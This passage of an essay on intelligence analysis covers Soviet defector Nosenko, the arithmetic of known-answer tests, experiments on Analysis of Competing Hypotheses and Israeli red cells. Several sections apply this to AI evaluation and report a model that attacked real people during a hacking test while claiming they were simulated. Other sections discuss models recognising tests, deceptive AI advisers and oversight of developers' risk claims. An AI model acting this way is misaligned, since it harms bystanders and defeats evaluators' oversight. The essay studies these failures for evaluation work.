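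People tended to choose the criterion that suited their work. Counterintelligence officers had seen what men like Felfe could do and knew of warnings from defectors that most of their colleagues had never heard. Officers who handled reports were used to judging a source by what he produced. Heuer's explanation is persuasive, but it rests on one case, and some people may have chosen a criterion because they had already made up their minds.

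Three officers who reviewed the case in 1968 got around the problem with a rule that if any one of them considered an anomaly important, the other two had to address it. They narrowed Bagley's hundreds of anomalies to 14, and two of the three decided that Nosenko was genuine. The third, a leading advocate of the master plot theory, still voted that the KGB controlled Nosenko, but with much less confidence.

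Bagley never accepted this outcome. In 1981 he sent a new CIA director a long study arguing that the agency's acceptance of Nosenko was itself a sign of continuing Soviet penetration. Another officer, Jack Fieldhouse, examined his arguments and rejected them point by point. Bagley had a better case than his defeat suggests. Even Stewart agreed that many of Nosenko's statements were blatantly false, and some of the later explanations were plausible but did not refute Bagley's arguments. The strongest evidence against Bagley's view came afterwards, when a series of new sources from inside the KGB failed to report any such plot.

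Heuer had a personal stake in the Nosenko affair. According to a CIA obituary, *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared that his position in the affair would hold back his career. The preface to a later reprint of his study suggests that clearing Nosenko may have contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was already selling secrets to the KGB when the study appeared in 1987.

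### The arithmetic of known-answer tests

The CIA tested Nosenko partly by asking him about embassy operations it already knew of. Passing such a test is evidence of honesty only if a deceiver might have failed it.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 sources are deceptive, so each has a 5 per cent chance of being deceptive. An evaluator asks each source 20 questions he already knows the answers to. Honest sources always pass. If the deceptive ones always pass too, he rules out none of the 1,000 sources, and the chance stays at 5 per cent however many questions he asks.

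Now suppose that a deceiver fails each question with a probability of 10 per cent. He passes all 20 with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. About six of the 50 deceivers get through, along with all 950 honest sources, so a source who has passed everything has a 0.6 per cent chance of being deceptive. In general, if a deceiver passes each test with probability p, the chance after n passes is:

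(0.05 × pⁿ) ÷ (0.05 × pⁿ + 0.95)

An evaluator rarely knows whether a deceiver can recognise the tests. The last column of the table shows the results if there is a 50 per cent chance that the deceiver recognises all of them and a 50 per cent chance that it recognises none, in which case it has a 10 per cent chance of failing each one.

| Tests passed | Deceiver always passes | Deceiver fails 10% of tests | Even chance of either |
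|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.03% | 2.6% |

In the last column, more testing cannot bring the chance below about 2.6 per cent, because it removes only the deceivers who don't recognise the tests. The evaluator would therefore do better to make the tests harder to recognise than to add more of the same kind. Partial recognition is less damaging. A deceiver who recognised a random half of the tests would still fail 5 per cent of them overall, so the evaluator could reach 0.6 per cent, but would need about 41 passes instead of 20.

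Honest sources sometimes fail tests too, as Nosenko did. If the chance of deception starts at 5 per cent, and honest sources fail 2 per cent of tests while deceivers fail 10 per cent, one failure raises that chance to about 21 per cent. One pass lowers it only to 4.6 per cent. A failure therefore deserves much more attention than a pass, as long as the evaluator has a realistic idea of how often honest sources fail, which Nosenko's interrogators did not have.

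### AI models that recognise tests

Some AI models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make good behaviour in a test weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It can also serve as an excuse for bad behaviour, as in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

In July 2026 AISI was giving models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs across several models, AISI reported, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software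 project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

One innocent explanation is that the model believed the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the exercise in simulated settings. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That conclusion happened to be true in the replays but had been false in July. Because the model's reasoning was much the same in both situations, an evaluator could not use it to tell whether anyone was in danger.

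The innocent explanation also leads to a prediction of the kind Heuer wanted. If the model attacked only because it thought nobody was real, it should attack less when told that the target is a real person with no part in the exercise. AISI (2026) found that this information did not lower the attack rate. The model may not have believed it. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic called the conduct in the original incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

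Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a failure can reveal much more than a pass. Otherwise evaluators could excuse any bad result by saying that the model knew it was only a test, and the belief that the model is safe would become as hard to disprove as the master plot.

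Good results can also be explained away. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognising the test. Someone who puts all good behaviour down to test recognition can never learn that a model is safe. But in tests that the newer models cannot recognise, they should behave just as well if training explains the improvement, and worse if recognition does.

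AISI has tried to build tests that meet this need. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed sabotage. None of the models could reliably distinguish the test records from records of real use. This makes the result better evidence than a pass on a test that the model recognises, but it covers only the kinds of sabotage and situations that the researchers tried. Two of the Claude models often refused openly to do some of the work, which an evaluator can see.

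### METR's doubts about a finding of low risk

AI developers face the same problem when they assess their own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment (aims or behaviour their developers did not intend) that is both widespread and unknown. It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the particular training it used and its alignment test results. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

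METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In Heuer's terms, they were relying on a lack of means, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

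They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits what anyone can learn from the finding. Suppose the methods produce a finding of low risk 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 per cent of the time when it is high. That finding would then reduce a 10 per cent chance of high risk only to about 7.6 per cent. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by planting known faults in models and publishing how many its assessors find, though assessors who find planted faults might still miss natural ones.

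METR's review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, much as an analyst at headquarters works only from what the collector sends. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, though the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

When a company's models score better on benchmarks after training, it is hard to tell whether the training made them safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An outsider can't rule out the second possibility without knowing how closely the training resembled the tests.

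### The five criteria applied to AI advice

Suppose an AI system advises a government to arm an ally, and an official wonders whether the system is deceiving him. Considering motive helps if he suspects the developer, or an intruder who has tampered with the system, because he can ask who would gain from the arms deal. It helps less if he suspects the system itself, because he can imagine an aim that would explain any advice it gives. A possible motive is a reason to test the system, but it isn't enough to decide whether the system is deceiving him. Heuer's suggestion that analysts look at the adversary's past practice is more useful here, because evaluators can count how often similar systems have misled people in similar work.

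The official can easily collect anomalies from an AI system by questioning it repeatedly. But honest systems also contradict themselves and invent facts, so he needs to know how often they do so before he treats a contradiction as suspicious. He may also have the wrong idea of what is normal, as the CIA did with Nosenko, especially if the system reasons better than he does.

The official could test the advice by comparing it with that of an older system he trusts. If the older system is less capable, though, the new one may fail the comparison because it is right. Questions with known answers are a firmer standard, but they will catch a deceptive system only if it cannot tell them from real requests and would have some reason to lie when answering them.

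**Cost accounting** is much less informative when the source is an AI system. The KGB could not take back the microphones after Nosenko had revealed them, but an AI system gives nothing up by answering a million chemistry questions correctly. Its helpfulness is therefore weak evidence of whether it would deceive the official about the ally. Help is stronger evidence when it would damage the hidden aim he is worried about. For instance, if he fears that the system is protecting other copies of itself, he should worry less after it reports a serious fault that leads the developer to withdraw them all. Even that is weaker evidence than it would be from a spy, because he has to guess both the aim and what the system would sacrifice for it.

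Prediction works best, partly because an evaluator can repeat the experiment. Suppose an AI system says an ally needs weapons because its neighbour has moved 12 brigades to the border. An official can change the file to show two brigades, write down his prediction that an honest adviser would usually change its recommendation, and then ask again in a fresh session. If the system keeps finding new reasons to arm the ally, he has grounds for suspicion. But he has to know which changes should matter. He may not know if the system reasons much better than he does, and an honest adviser might still recommend the weapons for a reason he has not thought of.

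## Structured techniques for weighing evidence

Bagley and Solie reached opposite verdicts on Nosenko partly because each looked for the kind of evidence he already trusted. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures meant to expose and correct this sort of reasoning. The analyst writes down his assumptions, the explanations he has considered and how the evidence bears on each explanation, so that he or a colleague can look for mistakes. Heuer, who wrote the study of the Nosenko case, also devised the best known of these techniques, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH).

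For years American analysts were free to ignore such methods. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, official reviews put part of the blame on analysts' reasoning. A popular explanation was confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports what one already believes. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made the techniques compulsory for American agencies under the name "alternative analysis", and they became a regular part of analysts' training. Britain made similar changes. Agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, though hardly anyone had tested them.

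### Checking key assumptions

In a key assumptions check, the analyst writes down his conclusion and then everything that would have to be true for it to hold, including things that seem too obvious to mention. He asks why he believes each assumption, what could make it false, and whether the conclusion would survive without it. This should leave him with a short list of unconfirmed assumptions that the conclusion depends on. He can then try to confirm them, or at least tell the reader what they are.

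In December 2002, such a list for Iraq's mobile laboratories would have included the assumptions that Curveball had worked where he said he had, that the supporting sources were genuine, and that inspectors had found nothing because Iraq hid things well. Nobody had confirmed any of the three. Seeing them together might have made the analysts less confident, but people can list an assumption without doubting it, and analysts who could imagine a false wall could probably have defended every assumption on the list.

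Researchers have tested few of these techniques. Most of their experiments concern ACH, which also asks analysts to record their assumptions.

### ACH with a small example

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) sets out the method in eight steps. An analyst who wants to know whether the army by the river is about to cross first lists hypotheses that exclude one another and cover every possibility, simplified here to a crossing and an exercise. Second, he lists the evidence, including anything he would expect to see but hasn't. Third, he draws a matrix with a row for each item of evidence and works along each row, rating how well the item fits each hypothesis, from +2 (very consistent) to −2 (very inconsistent).

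| Evidence | The army will cross | The army is holding an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| It has cancelled soldiers' leave | +2 | 0 |
| It has sent blood to field hospitals | +2 | 0 |
| It has brought up bridging equipment | +2 | +1 |
| It has given officers maps of the far bank | +2 | 0 |
| It has never left barracks in spring | −2 | −1 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

The fourth step is to delete evidence that fits both hypotheses equally well, such as a report of extra lorries on the road. In the fifth, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and provisionally favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. He then checks whether his conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, reports how likely each hypothesis is relative to the others, and lists future events that would support or undermine his conclusion.

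In this example ACH favours the exercise, even though four of the five items point strongly to a crossing and almost nothing points to an exercise. Heuer wanted analysts to concentrate on contrary evidence because they can easily find support for a favourite theory, and the same evidence often supports its rivals too. The idea resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science, in which no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white but one black swan can disprove it. The last row makes a crossing on Friday less likely but doesn't disprove it in the same way, because an army that has never moved in spring could still do so this year.

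A Bayesian calculation uses the whole table. Let +2 mean that the analyst would expect to see the evidence 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true, and let +1, 0, −1 and −2 mean 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent. If the items are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of a crossing is:

(0.9 ÷ 0.5) × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) × (0.9 ÷ 0.7) × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) × (0.1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 2.5

An analyst who began at even odds should now think a crossing about 71 per cent likely, so ACH has favoured the wrong hypothesis. If he had begun at 10 per cent, he would end at 22 per cent, and the exercise would still be more likely. ACH would then be right only by luck, because it ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

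The multiplication overstates the evidence if a single order explains the cancelled leave, the blood and the maps. ACH has the same weakness. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent.

Small differences in how analysts use the scale can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count more heavily against hypothesis B. They all rate the items against A at −1 each, for a total of −5. For the items against B, the first analyst gives three −2s, the second gives two −2s and a −1, and the third, who uses −2 sparingly, gives three −1s. B therefore scores −6, −5 or −3, so the first analyst favours A, the second has a tie and the third favours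 B.

### Tests of ACH

Dhami and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a known answer. A captured man belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of a region's population. The analysts knew which of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, the man had, and how common each feature was in each tribe. Half the analysts, chosen at random, had to use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), after half a day's training in it. The others could work however they liked.

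The most likely tribe was the Conda, at 46 per cent. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH picked it, as did eight of the 24 others who reached a conclusion, so neither group did much better than guessing. Only three analysts in the ACH group took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 in the other group. On the problem's figures, an analyst who weighed all 12 features perfectly but ignored size would have favoured the Acanda, at about 36 per cent, even though they were the smallest tribe and the least likely, at 8 per cent.

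The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it. The individual probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. With groups this small, both differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the evidence that ACH failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. ACH made the analysts much better at recognising which features were informative, but those who were best at this were no more accurate than the rest of their group.

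Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the method's rule of counting only negative ratings. Nineteen added up the evidence for and against, which is more sensible but isn't ACH. The experiment therefore tested the method as newly trained analysts use it, and Heuer might have said that they had not really applied it.

Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist, using a background check and two informants with Admiralty grades. Participants first estimated how likely information with each grade was to be accurate. Suppose someone takes "likely" on the background check to mean 75 per cent, F3 55 per cent and A1 95 per cent. If the check and an F3 informant point to a street artist but an A1 informant points to a gang member, the probability that the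 suspect is a street artist is 16 per cent by Bayes' theorem.

On average, participants stayed much closer to 50 per cent than their own figures justified, and ACH did not change this. When they judged two cases that were mirror images, their answers differed by 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without, though the gap between those two figures was on the edge of statistical significance. Those using ACH also treated an informant who was right no more often than a coin toss as though his word were worth about 30 per cent as much as perfect evidence, when it should have had no weight.

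ACH was meant for people who have a theory they want to defend, and none of these tasks gave them one. Two other experiments came closer. Karvetski and Mandel cite a British test in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. The participants used the version that the Cabinet Office taught to Britain's intelligence services, on a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them choose six of 24 questions to ask. Half the questions could incriminate him and half could clear him. Students who had learned about ACH and students who had only read about biases both preferred the questions that could clear him. Because they showed no bias towards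 guilt for ACH to reduce, and many did not apply the method properly, this result is weak evidence about whether it works.

Analysts may also be less prone to confirmation bias than the reformers assumed. In a later experiment with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides and 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted just the contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes, did the same, but that group had only nine people. The layout of the ACH matrix may also be a mistake. Among 161 students and staff at a British university, those who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone than those who saw them in columns, as in ACH.

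### Correcting and averaging the analysts' answers

The researchers who tested the 50 British analysts had more success when they corrected the analysts' answers afterwards with simple arithmetic. If someone gives four tribes probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120 per cent. Subtracting five points from each gives the nearest set of numbers that adds up to 100, which is 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction cut the analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Dividing each number by the total instead cut it to 13.

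Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, and most of that gain came from the first two or three analysts. An agency could easily ask three analysts for separate probabilities and average them, instead of having one write a draft for the others to review.

Not all of this improvement reflects the analysts' knowledge, though. Anyone who gave every tribe 25 per cent would have been wrong by only 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst after the first correction. Averaging random numbers also reduces the error, because it pulls every answer towards the middle. But averaging more analysts put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not do, so the analysts' answers must have contained some information. These figures all come from a single problem, and the gains might be larger or smaller on other problems.

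### The case for ACH

Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who co-wrote a handbook of structured techniques, value the written record these techniques leave. A reviewer can audit a matrix, and two analysts who disagree can find the row they rate differently. In the British experiment, though, the record was often misleading. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, while the 16 analysts not using ACH whose working the researchers could check were all consistent. Still, a reviewer can see such a mismatch and ask about it. If the CIA's analysts had filled in a matrix for Curveball, the wall would have had its own row and a rating under the hypothesis that he was lying.

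In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence for 12 structured techniques and concluded that ACH was effective and that the research behind it was highly credible. Critics object that the early experiments were tiny, often lacked a proper control group and seldom measured accuracy. In one early experiment with 24 participants, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of analysis. Most of the larger experiments came after Coulthart's review. Mandel took part in several of the unfavourable ones, so it would help if other teams repeated them. However, the British test of the Iraq scenario was not his, and it also found no benefit.

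The critics also argue that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This is a reasonable argument against ACH's scoring rule, which ignores supporting evidence in both kinds of problem, but it is less convincing against writing down rival explanations. The tribe problem gave the analysts all four hypotheses, so they had no chance to overlook one.

### When the adviser fills in the matrix

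ACH assumes that the evaluator can list the possible explanations and judge how well the evidence fits each. An official whose AI adviser knows far more than he does may be unable to do either. If he asks whether the army will cross, the system can supply the hypotheses, the evidence and the ratings, and he can check only the addition. If it rated the blood supplies as very inconsistent with an exercise instead of neutral, the exercise would score −3 and the crossing would rank first. He can't tell which rating is right unless he knows how armies run exercises. The system might also leave out a hypothesis, such as a bluff to win concessions, without making the matrix look incomplete.

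He can guard against some of this by writing his own list of hypotheses first, including "something else", and then asking the system to add to it. He can also have a second system rate the evidence without seeing the first one's ratings, then look most closely at the rows where the ratings differ. A key assumptions check is useful when the assumptions are things he can look up, such as where the bridging equipment is. But if the system lists the assumptions, it may omit the most important one.

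Checking whether probabilities add up requires no knowledge of armies. The official can ask for the chance of a crossing in one session and the chance of no crossing in another. If the answers total 130 per cent, at least one is wrong. A total of 100 per cent is only mildly reassuring, because a coherent forecast can still be wrong.

### Writing down an estimate before hearing the advice

The official can also record his own estimate, with his reasons, before he sees what the system recommends, even if he can't follow its reasoning. Suppose he thinks an invasion is 15 per cent likely, and past tests show that the system's prediction of an invasion has a likelihood ratio of 8. If it predicts one, he should move to about 59 per cent, provided his estimate rests on something the system has not already used. If he hears the prediction first, he may persuade himself that he would have said 40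 per cent anyway. He would then move to 84 per cent, because he has counted the prediction twice.

People seem to be poor at noticing this kind of influence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. The summaries changed opinions more when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. The experiment measured influence rather than accuracy, since there is no correct opinion of these products.

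In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents about a civic decision and asked them to write an essay defending a choice. With 30 minutes, people who started without an AI model wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had it from the start. With only 10 minutes, those who had it from the start wrote better essays. An official would therefore need enough time to form an opinion worth recording, which he may not have in a crisis.

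In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), doctors gained nothing overall from giving their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's. The study had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first and then revised it scored 82, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine percentage points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with its help, so doctors risked little by relying on it.

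The experiment also revealed a problem with the AI, which seemed to copy the doctor's answer despite instructions to analyse each case before considering it. When the AI had seen the doctor's three suggested diagnoses, all three appeared in its own list in 48 per cent of the cases examined, compared with 3 per cent when it had not. An official should therefore write down his estimate and keep it from the system until the system has answered.

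Keeping a person's judgment separate from an AI's can give more accurate answers than letting the person accept or reject the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgments from 10 datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In their procedure, a person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This procedure was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. People whose first answer was wrong took the AI's correct advice only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right. The second person was worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but these were less common than its correct answers.

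If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all the answers are independent, the procedure is right with probability:

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

When people and the AI are each right 80 per cent of the time, the procedure is right 90 per cent of the time. But if the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and people only 60, the procedure's accuracy is 84 per cent, because the second person often overrules a correct answer. The result was similar for fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. The procedure was less accurate there than some forms of AI advice that came with an explanation.

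An official advised by a system that reasons much better than he does shouldn't give his own estimate equal weight. He can still use it to see how much the advice has changed his mind, and to ask the system about any information he had that it lacked. Once the outcome is known, he can also check which estimate was closer.

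## Red cells and official dissent

An analyst who lists his own assumptions may still defend them all, so intelligence services also appoint other people to object. They call a group that does this a red cell or red team, and a person who does it a devil's advocate. Israel set up one of the best-known examples after Egypt and Syria started a war in October 1973 that Israeli intelligence officers had considered unlikely.

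### What Israel assumed in 1973

Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, knew that Egyptian troops were gathering along the Suez Canal. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that it still rated an offensive a "low probability" up to 6 October, the day of the attack. Its officers relied on an assumption that Israelis now call the conception. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, described this as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, says instead that the officers assumed Egypt was waiting for mobile air defences, which would let it occupy most of Sinai.

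On either account, the Israelis assumed that President Anwar Sadat would fight only if he could win. Bar writes that Egypt wanted only to hold the banks of the canal until a ceasefire and so erase the humiliation of its defeat in 1967. Some reports had pointed to this more limited aim. After the war, a former head of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, looked for reports that had contradicted the conception. He told Bar that officers had judged most of them unreliable and so had never filed them. Anyone who compared a new warning with the files would have found little to support it.

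### Ashraf Marwan

The conception owed much to one spy, Ashraf Marwan, who was the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and an aide to Sadat. From about 1970 he gave Egyptian state documents to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Some of them recorded Sadat's demands for the long-range weapons he said he needed before he could fight. The documents confirmed Israeli leaders' existing belief that their army deterred Egypt. But in late 1972 Sadat decided to fight without those weapons, and Aman kept assuming that he would wait for them.

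On the night before the attack, Marwan met the Mossad's chief, Zvi Zamir, in London and told him that war would begin at sunset the next day. It began at about two in the afternoon. Eli Zeira, who ran Aman in 1973 and lost his post over the failure, later argued that Marwan was a double agent. Zeira pointed out that the warning came very late and gave the wrong hour, and that Marwan had raised false alarms before. Zamir and the Mossad always maintained that he was genuine. Marwan died in 2007 after falling from the balcony of his London flat, and Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, then called him a patriot.

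Both sides have a stake in the answer. If Marwan was a double agent, Zeira was the victim of a clever deception, and the Mossad's most celebrated source was a fraud. A late warning, like Garbo's letter about the convoy, is weak evidence of honesty. But Marwan's warning let Israel begin calling up reserves some hours before the attack, and Egypt could have prevented that by having him say nothing. Egypt and Syria had also chosen the afternoon for the attack only a few days earlier, so a genuine spy who was abroad could easily have missed the change. Both points favour his defenders, though they don't settle the matter.

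His loyalty may matter less to the history of the conception than the argument suggests, because a completely loyal spy could have supplied the same documents, and they would still have gone out of date.

### Three ways to challenge a judgment

A devil's advocate in Aman would have made the strongest case against its conclusion that Egypt would not attack. Someone reasoning as the adversary would have asked what Sadat could gain from a war he expected to lose on the battlefield. A separate team could also have analysed the raw reports without seeing Aman's conclusion.

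Services often give all three jobs to the same unit, but each job corrects different mistakes. Israel had misjudged Sadat's aims, so reasoning from his point of view would probably have helped most. A second team working from Aman's files would have missed the reports that nobody had filed.

After the war, Aman created a unit to challenge its own assessments and called it Ipcha Mistabra, which Bar translates as "the opposite is true". The Agranat Commission had wanted broader changes, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the army and an analysis unit in the Mossad. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, finds that most of its recommendations did not last. Aman resisted losing its leading position, and politicians had little interest in forcing the change. By October 2023, Bar writes, the challenge unit had fewer officers and a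 lower-ranking commander than before, and had lost its relevance.

### The warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The head of Ipcha Mistabra had warned of such a confrontation four times in the previous three weeks. *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, a Times of Israel article based on an Israeli television report, lists written notes on 21 and 26 September, a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and a debate before the head of Aman the next day. The officer argued that Hamas would act soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He said the notes went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". This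 is his own account, from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, but anyone with access to the notes could check it.

As reported, the notes explained why Hamas might want a confrontation but gave no date, place or method, so a general who believed them would not have known which battalion to move. The warnings were also not new. Bar counts four earlier documents in which Aman and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, warned of a growing danger of war, mostly a war on several fronts. When Aman's leaders asked to brief the security cabinet on that danger, politicians refused.

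The officer's position probably weakened his warning too. Suppose a devil's advocate would write such a note 90 per cent of the time if an attack were coming and 60 per cent of the time if none were, because disagreeing is his job. His note then raises a 5 per cent chance of attack only to about 7 per cent. If an ordinary analyst would send a warning half the time before an attack and 2 per cent of the time otherwise, her warning would raise the same chance to about 57 per cent. A reader therefore has to judge a devil's advocate by his reasons and evidence, because his objection alone should barely change the reader's estimate.

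Unit 8200, another part of Aman, had much better evidence. It had obtained a Hamas plan to invade southern Israel, which the Israelis called Jericho Wall. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes a sergeant in the unit who warned senior intelligence officers that Hamas was training to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me". On 28 September her superiors agreed to discuss her findings after the holidays, but Hamas attacked before they met. The devil's advocate had permission to dissent and a wide readership, but in the published account of his warnings he argues from regional politics and does not mention the plan.

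A false alarm may also have made commanders more sceptical. According to some reports, Hamas planned to attack at Passover that spring but called it off when it noticed Israeli forces preparing. If so, whoever raised the alarm was right, but the warning would still have counted as a mistake in any track record.

The army's later reviews support the view that Israel had enough information. Roll describes one, published in early 2025, which blamed officers' misreading of the signs on the belief that Israel was deterring Hamas. That November the army released the findings of a committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general. Lappin (2025) reports in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* that the committee identified six main causes. One, according to Israel National News, was a failure to engage with the Jericho Wall plan. The committee concluded that a lack of intelligence did not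 cause the surprise.

These are the army's judgments of itself, and the committee found that five of the army's earlier investigations needed redoing (Bob, *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations*). Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). In September 2026 the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary". He argues that he is being blamed for broader failures (Ganot, 2026, *'Targeted killing'*). Dismissing him may not encourage others to speak up. The October Council, a group of victims' families and survivors, claimed in 2026 that many soldiers were still afraid to warn their commanders of dangers in case they seemed a nuisance.

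### The American attempts

American analysts had also failed to predict the 1973 war. William Colby, who had become the CIA's director a month before it began, wanted to make challenging judgments a regular part of how the agencies reached them. In January 1974 a member of his staff tried out the role of devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Colby's staff then spent most of the year asking current and former intelligence managers how to make the role permanent.

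Most of the managers disliked the idea. Some said that an advocate known to be playing a part would drift into increasingly extreme positions. Others asked what a policymaker should do with a dissenting paper that its author might not believe. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of national estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are. Richard Shryock, who led the reviews of past failures, thought the challenger should help analysts notice what they had overlooked rather than send dissents to policymakers. He wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all of the daily intelligence.

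Colby's staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to affect anyone's work. In February 1975 they sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important, controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong, but there is no sign that Colby acted on the proposal.

The following year the CIA let outside teams analyse its evidence on Soviet forces. The two that studied air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively with the agency's analysts. A third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and wrote a long attack on the analysts, which was leaked. Its members already held strong views on the subject, so their disagreement with the CIA was poor evidence that the CIA was wrong.

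The CIA got a permanent challenge group only after the surprise attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later, its director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a Red Cell to think unconventionally and write papers meant to provoke thought, not to give the agency's official view. By March 2003 the cell was writing about what might happen if Saddam Hussein went into exile. Such papers can help policymakers imagine more possibilities, but they could not have shown whether Curveball had worked where he said he had.

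### The building in the Syrian desert

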